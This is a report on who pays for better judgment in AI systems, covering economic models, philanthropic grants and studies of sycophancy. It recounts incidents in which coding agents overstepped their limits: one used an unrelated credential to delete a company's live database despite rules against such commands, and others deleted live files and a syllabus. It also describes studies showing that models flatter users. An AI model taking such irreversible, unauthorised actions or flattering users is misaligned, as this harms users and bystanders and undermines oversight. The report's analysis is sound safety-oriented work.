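# Who Pays for Better Judgment in AI Systems: Markets, Grants and Their Results

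## What judgment in an AI system is, and who could pay for it

Judgment in an AI system is the ability to foresee the consequences of an action, to know how sure a prediction is, and to hold back or ask when that is wiser. It differs from task skill, which is the ability to complete specified work, such as writing code that passes its tests. The difference matters most for agents, AI systems that act for a user by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Developers can spend money on improving either ability. The economic question is whether anyone has a reason to pay for judgment itself, or whether the money goes to task skill and judgment improves only as much as the tasks require.

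### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* follows the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, caused a 30-hour outage. Some of PocketOS's customers could not find the records of people arriving to pick up their cars.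 Railway later recovered the data.

The agent carried out the deletion competently. It found a working credential and sent a valid request to Railway's programming interface, which succeeded. But it did not correctly predict what else depended on that volume, and it did not try to check before doing something that nobody could undo through that interface. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", meaning how far the damage from one command can spread. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying". Live Science cautions against taking this as a confession, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation.

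Crane wrote that PocketOS was running the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules in its configuration. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the rules barred destructive or irreversible commands unless a person asked for them. Paying for a top model and giving it a written prohibition did not restrain the agent in this case, though one incident doesn't show how often that happens.

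Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident Railway extended the same delay to its programming interface. It also promised to make clearer how much access each kind of token gives, because the token in this case gave access to the whole account when a narrower one would have been enough. Railway had some interest in describing the problem as one of agents in general, since Crane blamed its setup too. These changes limit the damage from an agent's poor judgment without improving that judgment, and a firm with a fixed budget may well prefer them to paying for a better agent.

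Skill and judgment overlap, because planning needs some prediction. An agent that writes a program has to anticipate what the program will do when it runs. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from September 2026 that involves both, taken from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer gave an agent eleven repair jobs and told it to work on copies. Ten went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to clear out a test environment containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to files stored elsewhere. It followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files. A programmer could fairly call this a gap in task skill, since the agent didn't know how junctions behave. But judgment includes knowing what to do about one's own ignorance, and a careful worker who knew no more about junctions might have tried the command on one folder first, or listed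 the files before deleting them.

Abdelwahab also claims that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going. The September agent instead told the developer to stop and read what had happened. Similarly, the agent in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* left its user a note admitting the deletion. Evidently, an agent can report damage honestly after failing to foresee it.

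Because of the overlap, a customer who pays for an agent that can finish longer jobs also pays for some prediction. But the customer may not pay for attention to rare harms, harms to others, or situations in which the agent should stop. An agent that checks before deleting and one that skips the check and gets lucky will both pass a test that measures only whether the job got done.

### Differential development

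Paying for one kind of progress ahead of another is known as differential development, which means deliberately speeding up risk-reducing abilities relative to risky ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because bans get broken and, for some technologies, a single breach is fatal. People can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps their order. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, protective gear and sensors sooner and biological weapons later. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security in most cases.

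*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes an older objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that technologies and the sciences beneath them are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the bad ones. He pointed to attempts to keep secret military science apart from open science, which he thought succeeded for perhaps half a decade. Bostrom proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive rather than suppressing any of them, and that can be useful even if the change lasts only a few years. Von Neumann's objection still matters for AI, because if the same training makes a model both a better coder and a better forecaster, it may be impossible to fund better forecasting separately.

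Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, wrote that the approach requires people to be able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing relative to other technologies. They found that both are sometimes possible, and used low-emission energy as their model, where the relative timing of technologies can limit the harm from climate change. They expected the idea to inform government research budgets and regulation, philanthropic funders, and corporate social responsibility programmes, but did not list ordinary customers.

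For AI, the argument depends on small differences in timing. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, concedes that the market will supply most valuable applications soon after they become possible, so a funder might speed up the obvious ones by a few weeks and the neglected ones by many months, or even years. It argues that when capabilities change fast, a few months can decide whether a protective ability arrives before the danger it is meant to address. The companion *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that speeding things up is easier than slowing them down, since one willing group can do it without anyone else's agreement. It also warns that the effort could come to nothing if the grant displaces work a company would have done anyway, if automation later makes the same work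 trivially easy, or if a new generation of models makes it obsolete.

### Understanding and building

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, offers the most direct reply to the worry that all AI abilities improve together. "AI for epistemics" usually means AI tools and research meant to help people find out what is true, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and argument analysers. Finnveden distinguishes AI that is useful for understanding and predicting the world from AI that is useful for building new technologies. His central examples of the first are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and his examples of the second are coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, without being confident, that it is good for the first kind to advance faster, because new technologies cause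 accidents and reach people who would misuse them, and better understanding could reduce both risks.

He gives four reasons why the two might come apart:

- Building usually has better empirical feedback. Code passes its tests or fails them within minutes, while a forecast about the effects of a policy may take years to resolve.
- Precise mathematical models are usually easier to make in building, and more helpful there.
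- Technology is usually more specialised and modular, whereas understanding depends on combining a lot of messy evidence from different disciplines.
- Technology is usually less political, so people working on understanding more often have to detect and correct for political bias.

Finnveden says that all four have exceptions. They support only the modest conclusion that the best methods for the two kinds of work differ somewhat. A model trained hard on building may still become good at understanding, and he expects large spillovers. Industry already has huge incentives to train models on synthetic data, to make agents that pursue longer tasks, and to have them operate software made for humans, and he thinks this will make AI much better at epistemic work too. He therefore advises funders not to fund such projects. He also warns against funding projects that rely on encoding human expertise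 and will be overtaken by methods that use more computing power, a tendency AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". He would instead fund work such as systems that write and resolve forecasting questions automatically, and experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth in areas where answers are hard to check.

The feedback point seems the strongest of the four, partly because it also explains a shortage of money. Finnveden observes that it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether someone has correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe, and buyers find it hard to pay for what they can't measure. But some forecasts resolve overnight, and he imagines training AI systems on questions about the next day's newspaper.

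Understanding and building differ in subject matter, but both require judgment. The PocketOS agent was doing building work when its judgment failed. A system that writes fluent policy analysis, which is understanding work, may also be badly overconfident. Funding for "understanding" does not necessarily go toward improving the judgment of a coding agent that can run a deletion command.

### Judgment in the agent and tools for people

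Two kinds of product are easy to confuse here: an agent that itself anticipates damage and stops, and a tool that helps a person decide better, for example by giving the probability that a war will spread or a drug trial will fail. The second kind includes AI for judgmental forecasting, which means giving probabilities for future events when data alone do not settle the answer. Most philanthropic grants in this area went to tools for people and the research behind them. Forethought's case for epistemic applications also rests mainly on helping their users, since it argues that people who can see a challenge coming are more likely to handle it well.

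Such a grant would also improve agents only if skill at forecasting public events carried over to predicting the effects of the model's own actions. There is some reason to expect this, since both tasks go better when the model lists the possible outcomes, looks up how often each one occurs, and distrusts the first story that comes to mind. But an election forecaster has weeks to read the news, and the forecast does not change the result. An agent about to delete a storage volume is predicting the result of its own next step, partway through a task, in a computer system whose layout it may have misread.

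The agent would also have to act on the prediction. PocketOS's agent had a written rule against destructive commands and ran one anyway, so it might have ignored a sound estimate of the danger too. Developers would have to use the grant's output as well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that a good benchmark gives developers a target and can provide the signal for automated training. A data set that a charity pays for could therefore end up shaping a commercial model. A cheaper route would leave the agent as it is and have a separate forecasting tool review risky commands before they run, but somebody would have to connect the tool to the agent, and users would have to put up with the delay.

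### Scoring a forecast

Any payer will want to know whether judgment has improved, and forecasters have a standard way to measure part of it. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches the results, so events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

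The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for forecasting a probability other than the true one, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is. If an event has a true chance of 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.30, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25.

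Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and their Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who sorts the same events into 90 percent and 10 percent groups, and is right about both rates, gets a better score of 0.09.

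The Brier score suits agents less well than forecasters because it barely penalizes them for ignoring a small risk of disaster. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a volume is live, deleting a live volume would cost the firm $50,000, and asking a human costs $5 in staff time. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000, so the agent should ask. An agent that puts the risk at zero will delete without asking, yet this error adds an average of only (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 to its penalty, compared with a penalty of 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. A developer could pay for an excellent average score on news questions and still have an agent that ignores this kind of danger.

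### The possible payers

Six kinds of payer could have a reason to spend money on judgment, each for different benefits. An individual user would get answers that need less checking and some protection for files like the law professor's. A firm that deploys agents would have fewer outages and could hand over work without a person approving every step. A developer would get a product that customers trust with wider access, along with fewer lawsuits and bad headlines. An insurer would get smaller claims, most likely by charging less to firms whose agents have a good record. A government would get better forecasts for its own decisions, and safety for people outside the contract, like the renters at the car counter, whose losses economists call externalities. A foundation would be paying for a useful ability to arrive months earlier than it otherwise would, so its grant would achieve very little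 if a company was about to build the same thing anyway.

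## Economic arguments for and against relying on the market

A firm will pay for a more careful agent as long as the extra care saves the firm more than it costs. Whether that produces enough spending on judgment depends mostly on who suffers when an agent makes a bad decision, and on whether buyers can tell a careful agent from a careless one. Economists studied both questions long before AI agents existed, using examples such as nuclear plants, used cars and schoolteachers. Their work gives four reasons to expect too little spending: harm to outsiders, limited liability, quality that buyers cannot see, and rewards for whatever is easy to measure.

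### Accidents that someone else pays for

Economists usually trace the argument about externalities to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). People do too much of something when part of its cost falls on others, and they spend too little on preventing harm that others will suffer. The legal economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives a standard for how much prevention is enough. Let *x* be the amount a party spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if one happens. The efficient level of care minimizes

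*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. A firm that bears only a fraction *s* of the loss will minimize *x* + *s* *p*(*x*)*L* instead, so it stops spending sooner.

Suppose a firm's agents cause one accident a year on average. Each accident costs $1 million, of which the firm bears 20 percent and other people bear the rest. Upgrading to a better agent would cost the firm $200,000 a year and halve the accident rate. The upgrade would save society $500,000 a year but save the firm only $100,000, so the firm declines it, leaving society $300,000 a year worse off. If a court made the firm pay for all the damage, the upgrade would save the firm $500,000 a year, and the firm would buy it.

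Making the firm pay for all the harm it causes works only if it has the money. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay what a court awards. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident that does $100,000 of damage. That person stands to lose no more from the accident than from one that does $30,000 of damage.

Now suppose the expected harm is the same but accidents are rarer and larger, with a 5 percent chance each year of a $20 million loss. The upgrade halves that chance, so it still saves society $500,000 a year. But a firm with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million. The upgrade cuts its expected loss from $250,000 a year to $125,000, so it again refuses to pay $200,000, even though it is legally liable for the full harm. Only a firm with more than $8 million in assets would buy the upgrade.

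That calculation assumes strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care. If courts treated the upgrade as due care, buying it would remove the firm's whole expected loss of $250,000, so the $5 million firm would buy it. The asset threshold for buying the upgrade would fall from $8 million to $4 million. Shavell proves the general result that injurers begin to take efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But a court would have to decide what counts as due care for an AI agent, and checking whether an agent had good enough judgment is much harder than checking whether a firm kept backups.

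Limited assets also affect whether a firm uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent earns the $5 million firm $600,000 a year before accidents. The firm expects to pay $250,000 in damages, so it uses the agent. The total expected harm is $1 million a year, or $500,000 if the firm buys the upgrade for $200,000. Either way, the harm plus any upgrade price exceeds what the agent earns, so society would be better off if the firm did the work some other way. Shavell's comparable case is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

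Insurance could restore the incentive, but this firm has little reason to buy any. Full cover at a fair price would be $1 million a year, most of it for losses the firm would never have to pay. If the law required cover, the effect on care would depend on whether the insurer could verify the upgrade. If it could, it would cut the premium by $500,000, and the firm would buy the upgrade. If it couldn't, it would charge the same premium either way, and the firm would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because its own $5 million would no longer be at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that compulsory insurance helps when insurers can observe care and can do harm when they cannot. He also considered minimum asset requirements, which may undesirably shut out some poorer firms.

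In the 1986 article, Shavell expected insurers to have the most difficulty when the risk came from how people behave rather than from equipment they had installed, and one of his examples was the training of a nuclear plant's operators. An AI agent's judgment is also a matter of behaviour, so the same difficulty applies. But an insurer can put an AI model through thousands of trial jobs, which nobody could do with a plant operator.

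### Care that the buyer cannot see

Even a firm that bears all its own losses has to recognize a better agent before it will pay more for one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can work when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers see only the price. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value such a car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price, so they refuse to buy. The same happens at every price, so nobody trades.

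The market for AI agents hasn't collapsed like this, and a developer, unlike a car owner, chooses the quality of what it sells. But one part of Akerlof's argument still applies. He pointed out that when buyers judge a product by the average for its group, the return on good quality goes mainly to the whole group. If customers think of coding agents as somewhat reckless, a developer that spends heavily on restraint improves the reputation of all coding agents and may not be able to charge much more for its own.

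How serious this is depends on how soon buyers learn what they have bought. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes a classification that economists have built up since 1970. Buyers already know the characteristics of ordinary goods, such as petrol. They learn about search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before buying, and about experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where an expert seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs.

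An agent's task skill is mostly an experience good, since a programmer will know within a week or so whether it writes working code. Buyers need far longer to learn how well it judges rare dangers. Suppose one agent makes a destructive error in 1 job out of 1,000 and a better one in 1 out of 2,000. A firm that tries each on 200 jobs has an 82 percent chance of seeing no such error from the worse agent and a 90 percent chance with the better one, so it learns almost nothing from the trial about which to buy. The developer, who may have records of millions of jobs, can measure the difference easily. The seller therefore knows more than the buyer, as in Akerlof's model.

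Advice is closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers can't fully judge even after they buy it. If a client abandons a merger on an AI model's advice, the client never sees what the merger would have done. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observed that customers can still worry about an expert's work after the repair is finished and the bill is paid. This doesn't establish how much good judgment the market fails to supply. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) wrote that credence-goods markets are prone to inefficiency, but that results in the early literature depended heavily on each economic model's assumptions, and similar-looking models often produced contradictory results.

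### Rewards for what is easy to measure

People who can't observe judgment may reward something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several duties whose employer can measure only some of them well. (Economists call this worker the "agent", meaning a person and not a piece of software.) In their model the worker divides effort *t* among the tasks at a personal cost *C*(*t*), and the employer gets benefits *B*(*t*). The employer sees noisy measurements of the work and pays a wage that rises with each measurement at a rate α. The two of them together gain

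*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* αᵀΣα,

where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise in the measurements. The last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend on luck. It makes it expensive to reward a badly measured task, so the employer will keep the rate for that task low. But if the worker's cost depends only on the total effort, a high rate on an easily measured task then pulls effort away from the badly measured one.

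Their examples include factory workers who are paid by the piece and let quality slip or neglect the machines. They also discuss paying teachers according to test results, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

AI companies can easily measure whether a model finishes a coding task, but restraint is hard to measure. A team whose bonus depends on a coding benchmark will tend to work on the benchmark. Something similar can happen in training when a developer rewards a model for completed jobs. The mathematics of employee incentives doesn't apply directly, though, because a model earns no wage and effort is no personal burden to it.

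An employer has remedies for this that a market mostly lacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an important task is hard to measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no rewards for the measured tasks. No one can impose such a contract on the AI industry, and developers have a strong incentive to raise published scores as long as buyers choose models partly by them. Within a company, however, managers could follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that easily measured tasks should go in one job and the others in another. A separate team working on judgment would not have to choose between that work and the benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat constraints as a substitute for rewards where performance is hard to assess. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions can work this way, since it limits what an agent can do and doesn't require anyone to measure how careful the agent is.

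### What buyers already have reason to pay for

Buyers bear many of the losses from errors. The 20 percent share in the accident example was an assumption, and for many errors the true share is much higher. When an agent deletes its user's files, the user bears the loss. PocketOS suffered the outage along with its customers, who could shift part of their own loss back to it by leaving. In the example, a firm that bears more than 40 percent of the losses buys the upgrade without a new law or grant. A firm can make the right choice about a particular purchase even if its incentive is weaker than it should be.

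Reputation adds to what a firm has at stake. Akerlof described institutions that arise to deal with uncertain quality, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a brand lets customers retaliate by no longer buying. In the earlier example, the firm had $5 million in assets. If an accident would also cost its owners $4 million in future profits, which no court could seize, they would stand to lose $9 million. Cutting the chance of an accident by 2.5 percentage points would then be worth $225,000 a year to them, so they would pay the $200,000 it would cost. The largest AI developers have far more future business to protect than this.

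Concern for its reputation gives a developer a reason to prevent harm only if customers can connect the harm with its product. The connection is clear when an agent deletes a company's database in nine seconds and the company's founder writes about it. It is much harder to see when a model makes users slightly too confident in their plans, because each user sees only a few disappointing results, which could have many causes.

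Buyers who want AI agents to complete long jobs also pay for some foresight, which can be worth a lot to them. An agent with a 1 percent chance of ruining the job at each step will complete a 100-step job about 37 percent of the time. If better foresight halves the risk at each step, the agent will complete the job about 61 percent of the time. Developers therefore have good reason to supply this kind of foresight, but less reason to supply foresight that only prevents damage outside the job.

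Another argument for relying on the market is that cheaper task skill may make judgment more valuable. It draws on *Prediction Machines* (2018), in which the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction and so raises the value of things people use with it, including judgment. By judgment they mean working out how much each possible outcome matters. For example, estimating a 2 percent chance that a storage volume is live is prediction, and deciding how bad it would be to lose the volume is judgment. In this report, judgment also includes foreseeing consequences, so their argument doesn't directly show that AI systems with better judgment will become more valuable. If anything, it implies that cheap AI forecasts make human decisions about values more important.

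One can still make a similar argument in which task skill becomes cheap. If better judgment prevents $2 of expected damage per job, it is worth $200 a month to a firm that runs 100 jobs a month and $20,000 to one that runs 10,000. As agents get cheaper and firms use more of them, more firms will find an agent with better judgment worth its price. This seems right for actions that nobody can undo. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, task skill can replace judgment, because an agent can try something in a copy of the system, see what breaks, and start again. A firm that runs 10,000 jobs also still counts only its own share of the damage, so cheaper task skill raises spending on judgment without removing the externality.

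The arguments for and against relying on the market are mostly about different errors, so they conflict less than they appear to. Sellers have good reason to reduce errors that are frequent, easy to trace, and harmful to the buyer. The case for outside funding is stronger when an error is rare, hard to notice, or harmful mainly to people who had no part in the purchase.

### What a grant can add

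Even if the market pays too little for something, a grant may not help. The grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a forecasting tool would be worth $1 million a month to its users, and a company would release it in a year without any grant. A charity that releases it three months sooner gains the users $3 million, however much good the tool does over its lifetime. If the company responds by moving its team to another project, the gain also depends on what the team achieves there.

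Finnveden advises funders to avoid work whose results would come anyway, either from more computing power or from industry. One project he thinks meets both conditions is "past-casting", which means asking a model to forecast past events it has never read about. This would let researchers test long-range forecasting methods without waiting years for the answers. It requires a reliable way to date the training text, so that later news doesn't leak in, and may also require training a model on its data in chronological order. A developer would have to commit to that order before starting a large training run, which would be risky without evidence from smaller trials that it does no harm. A grant could pay for those trials.

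Finnveden sees some value even in work that soon becomes obsolete. The people who do it may learn skills they can use on later models, and an impressive demonstration could persuade AI companies or governments to invest. He isn't sure demonstrations would have this effect, since people may base their expectations on how clever a model seems overall and pay little attention to its forecasting record.

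Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are more optimistic about small gains in time. They reason that money and talent are flowing into AI because good opportunities remain untaken, so a funder can probably speed up almost any application by at least a little. How much this matters depends on when the danger is due. If a dangerous ability is due in January and a protective tool in March, a three-month speed-up puts the tool first. If the tool isn't due until the following January, the same speed-up shortens the unprotected period from twelve months to nine, a smaller but still real benefit. They base their case on reasoning about how markets behave, not on measured speed-ups. A funder who wants to change the order also has to guess both dates.

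Their appendices for Forethought suggest that funders facing that uncertainty look for applications that the market rewards poorly, and for work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human participants or biological experiments. High-quality data sets are also likely to stay useful longer than software built around one model's weaknesses.

In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) predicts more specifically what companies will leave undone. It expects companies to improve their models mainly on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly valuable, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would suggest. It therefore expects them to fix gross errors, such as research assistants inventing academic papers or court cases. But it thinks many subtler errors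 and biases will remain, because they make a model's reasoning less reliable without making the model less profitable.

Its examples include models whose answers shift with the wording of a question, models whose stated confidence doesn't match their accuracy, and models that give false accounts of their own reasons. A researcher could test for the last of these by asking the model to justify an answer, changing the factor it cited, and seeing whether the answer changes. Coefficient Giving thinks the market encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, because mild flattery often leaves users more satisfied.

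Part of the proposed remedy was to pay for evaluations and publish the results on websites that cover new models as they come out. Coefficient Giving hoped this would start a race to the top among developers. Such evaluations address two of the market's four problems. They let buyers see differences in quality that a short trial would miss, and they give developers a score for something that previously had none. They do much less about firms that can't pay for the damage they cause, or about harm to outsiders, since a buyer who knows an agent is reckless may still choose it if someone else will suffer the consequences.

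The argument is weaker for plain forecasting accuracy. Coefficient Giving wrote that frontier models might match the best human forecasters before 2030, even without special training. If so, a grant for a more accurate forecaster risks failing Finnveden's test about computing power. The call set a higher bar for new accuracy benchmarks, asking applicants to show why theirs would improve on existing ones. It also asked for forecasts that could guide a decision. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax might do that, but a change in a candidate's chance of winning from 45 to 60 percent has no clear policy implication for most people. Tools that break a vague question into forecastable parts, or explain a forecast to an official, seem less likely to appear just because models get bigger.

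Automation could again change what is worth funding. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that the quality of the underlying models held back epistemic tools until about 2024, and that the main shortage since then has been people willing to build the tools. Once AI systems can do most of the research and programming, anyone with a large enough computing budget could build strong tools quickly. The main constraints would then be computing power, people's willingness to trust and adopt the tools, and ground truth, a way to check whether an answer is right.

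On this view, a charity that spends money on programming may be buying something that will soon be very cheap. The article recommends collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as records of people's judgments about wise decisions. It also suggests that organizations with modest budgets but good incentives could evaluate tools publicly while richer ones build them. According to the article, people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting, and a good public track record would help adoption.

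Forethought also warns that a mediocre tool that gains users early may keep their trust because so many people already use it, and that commercial incentives could lead it to recommend itself over better rivals. This would weaken the argument from reputation, because brand names protect buyers only if brands that don't deserve their customers eventually lose them.

### Whether such grants speed up AI in general

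Some people who worry about AI risk object to all grants for better AI reasoning, because the work may produce training data or methods that make AI systems more capable at everything, including dangerous tasks. Coefficient Giving replied that its funding was modest, would go more to particular uses of AI than to fundamental improvements in models, and would support work that favoured transparency and calibration. It judged the net effect more likely to be good than bad.

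A grant too small to speed up AI can still improve its judgment, because $1 million is a lot of money in a neglected field that spends $5 million a year and almost nothing in an industry that spends hundreds of billions. This argument is weaker when the grant pays for an idea, because a training method that works is easy to copy, and a developer can apply it to anything. In subjects where data are scarce, such as long-range strategy, better judgment might even require models that learn more from fewer examples, and a method for doing that would improve almost every other ability too.

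Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest weighing the two effects against each other. They think an application such as an automated negotiator would have little influence on the pace of AI. It might add to excitement about AI and attract investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work. For an application with a larger influence, the comparison is between having the tool earlier and having more time to prepare for powerful AI. If a grant brings a tool forward by six months and powerful AI forward by one week, it is worthwhile unless a week of preparation is worth more than six months of the tool. People who disagree about the value of preparation time will therefore disagree about the grant.

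Finnveden recommends against working on how to train models mostly on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written, even though very long-range past-casting would need it. His reasons are that it would be very useful for AI capabilities in general and that he expects industry to work it out anyway. Funders who avoid what industry badly wants will often also avoid the projects that would most accelerate AI capabilities. Methods that industry would want but hasn't yet noticed are harder to judge. A successful demonstration, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend as a way to attract investment, could bring them to industry's attention.

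Better judgment could also lead to more accidents if people use agents more as a result. If an upgrade halves the number of accidents per job and firms respond by running three times as many jobs, total accidents rise by 50 percent. That may be acceptable when the extra jobs are valuable and the firms pay for the damage, but a firm that bears only 20 percent of the losses it causes will expand too far.

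Coefficient Giving tried to limit the risk by writing its call to avoid encouraging abilities with "agentic or deceptive potential" and to favour tools that help people understand and decide. This makes the grants less likely to speed up autonomous systems, but it also steers money away from the kind of system that deleted PocketOS's database. The call left some room for work on restraint, since it invited proposals to measure whether a model shows uncertainty by declining to answer or by asking the user a question. Such a test could be adapted to an agent that is about to run a command, but the agent's developer would probably have to pay for any training that followed.

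## Experiments on what users and benchmarks reward

Buyers may overlook good judgment during a trial and still prefer it when they see a careful answer next to a careless one. Researchers have tested this most often with sycophancy, because it is easy to write both a flattering and an honest reply to the same message. People go back to products they like, and developers also train models on what people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two replies, a "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the AI model to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

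### Flattery in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic data set in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being picked, with the others held constant. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthful replies were also picked more often. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement mattered mainly when the two replies were otherwise close.

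The same researchers then ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers chose between a reply that argued persuasively for the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognise. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so the experiment mostly measured whether people can spot a bad argument without help. They would probably have chosen the correction more often with a search engine, and might have chosen it less often if they had already believed the misconception.

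The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering reply above a bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the flattering reply 45 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues also told a model to flatter, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the preference model to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the selected replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth.

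### What flattery does to its users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They first tested AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases.

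They then ran two preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance. In one, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the flattering AI and people who got the critical one, on scales that go up to 7.

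| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

A developer that looked only at the bottom three rows would choose the flattering model. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals suggested a different measure when it invited experiments on how much better informed people are after they talk to a model. Users in the flattery experiments described the AI as objective or fair about equally often in both groups, so flattery seems to be another quality problem that buyers can't easily see.

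The comparison was starker than a real choice between products would be. In the live conversations, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People preferred the AI that always approved to the one that always condemned by a fairly small margin. An adviser with good judgment would side with some users and not others, and would ask what the other person had said. The experiments don't show that such an adviser would lose customers.

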